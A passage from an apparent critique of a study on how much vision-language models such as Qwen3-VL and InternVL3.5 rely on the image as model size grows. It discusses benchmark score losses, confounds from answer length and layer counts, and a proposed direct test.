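|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| LogicVista | 9.6 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 23.7 |
| MMStar | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| HallusionBench | 1.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

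As model size increases, the loss shrinks on WeMath, a set of mathematics problems, and grows on LogicVista, a set of logic puzzles. It shows no steady trend on the other two benchmarks. The results for InternVL3.5 are similarly mixed. From the 4B to the 38B model, the loss falls from 7.9 to 3.7 points on WeMath and rises from 9.6 to 11.6 points on LogicVista.

Even a consistent trend would be hard to interpret, because by the fiftieth token the model has already processed the image and may have written the relevant details into its answer. The test measures how much the model still uses the image later in its answer, which depends on the answer's length. On LogicVista, the 32B model's answers seem to have run past 300 tokens more often than the 8B model's. Deleting the image only at token 300 lowered the 32B model's score by 4.0 points and the 8B model's by 0.2. The large loss on LogicVista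 may therefore partly reflect longer answers.

Their other intervention keeps image tokens out of the last 5, 10 or 15 layers. It can't be used to rank the models either, because 15 layers are more than half of the 2B model's 28 but less than a quarter of the 32B model's 64.

The claim about size may be right, but the study doesn't establish it. A direct test would give all four Qwen3-VL models the same pictures at several sizes and compare a fixed percentile of the heads, such as the 99th, instead of the maximum. It would also remove or swap the picture before the model starts to answer and measure how far the log-odds of the correct answer fall.
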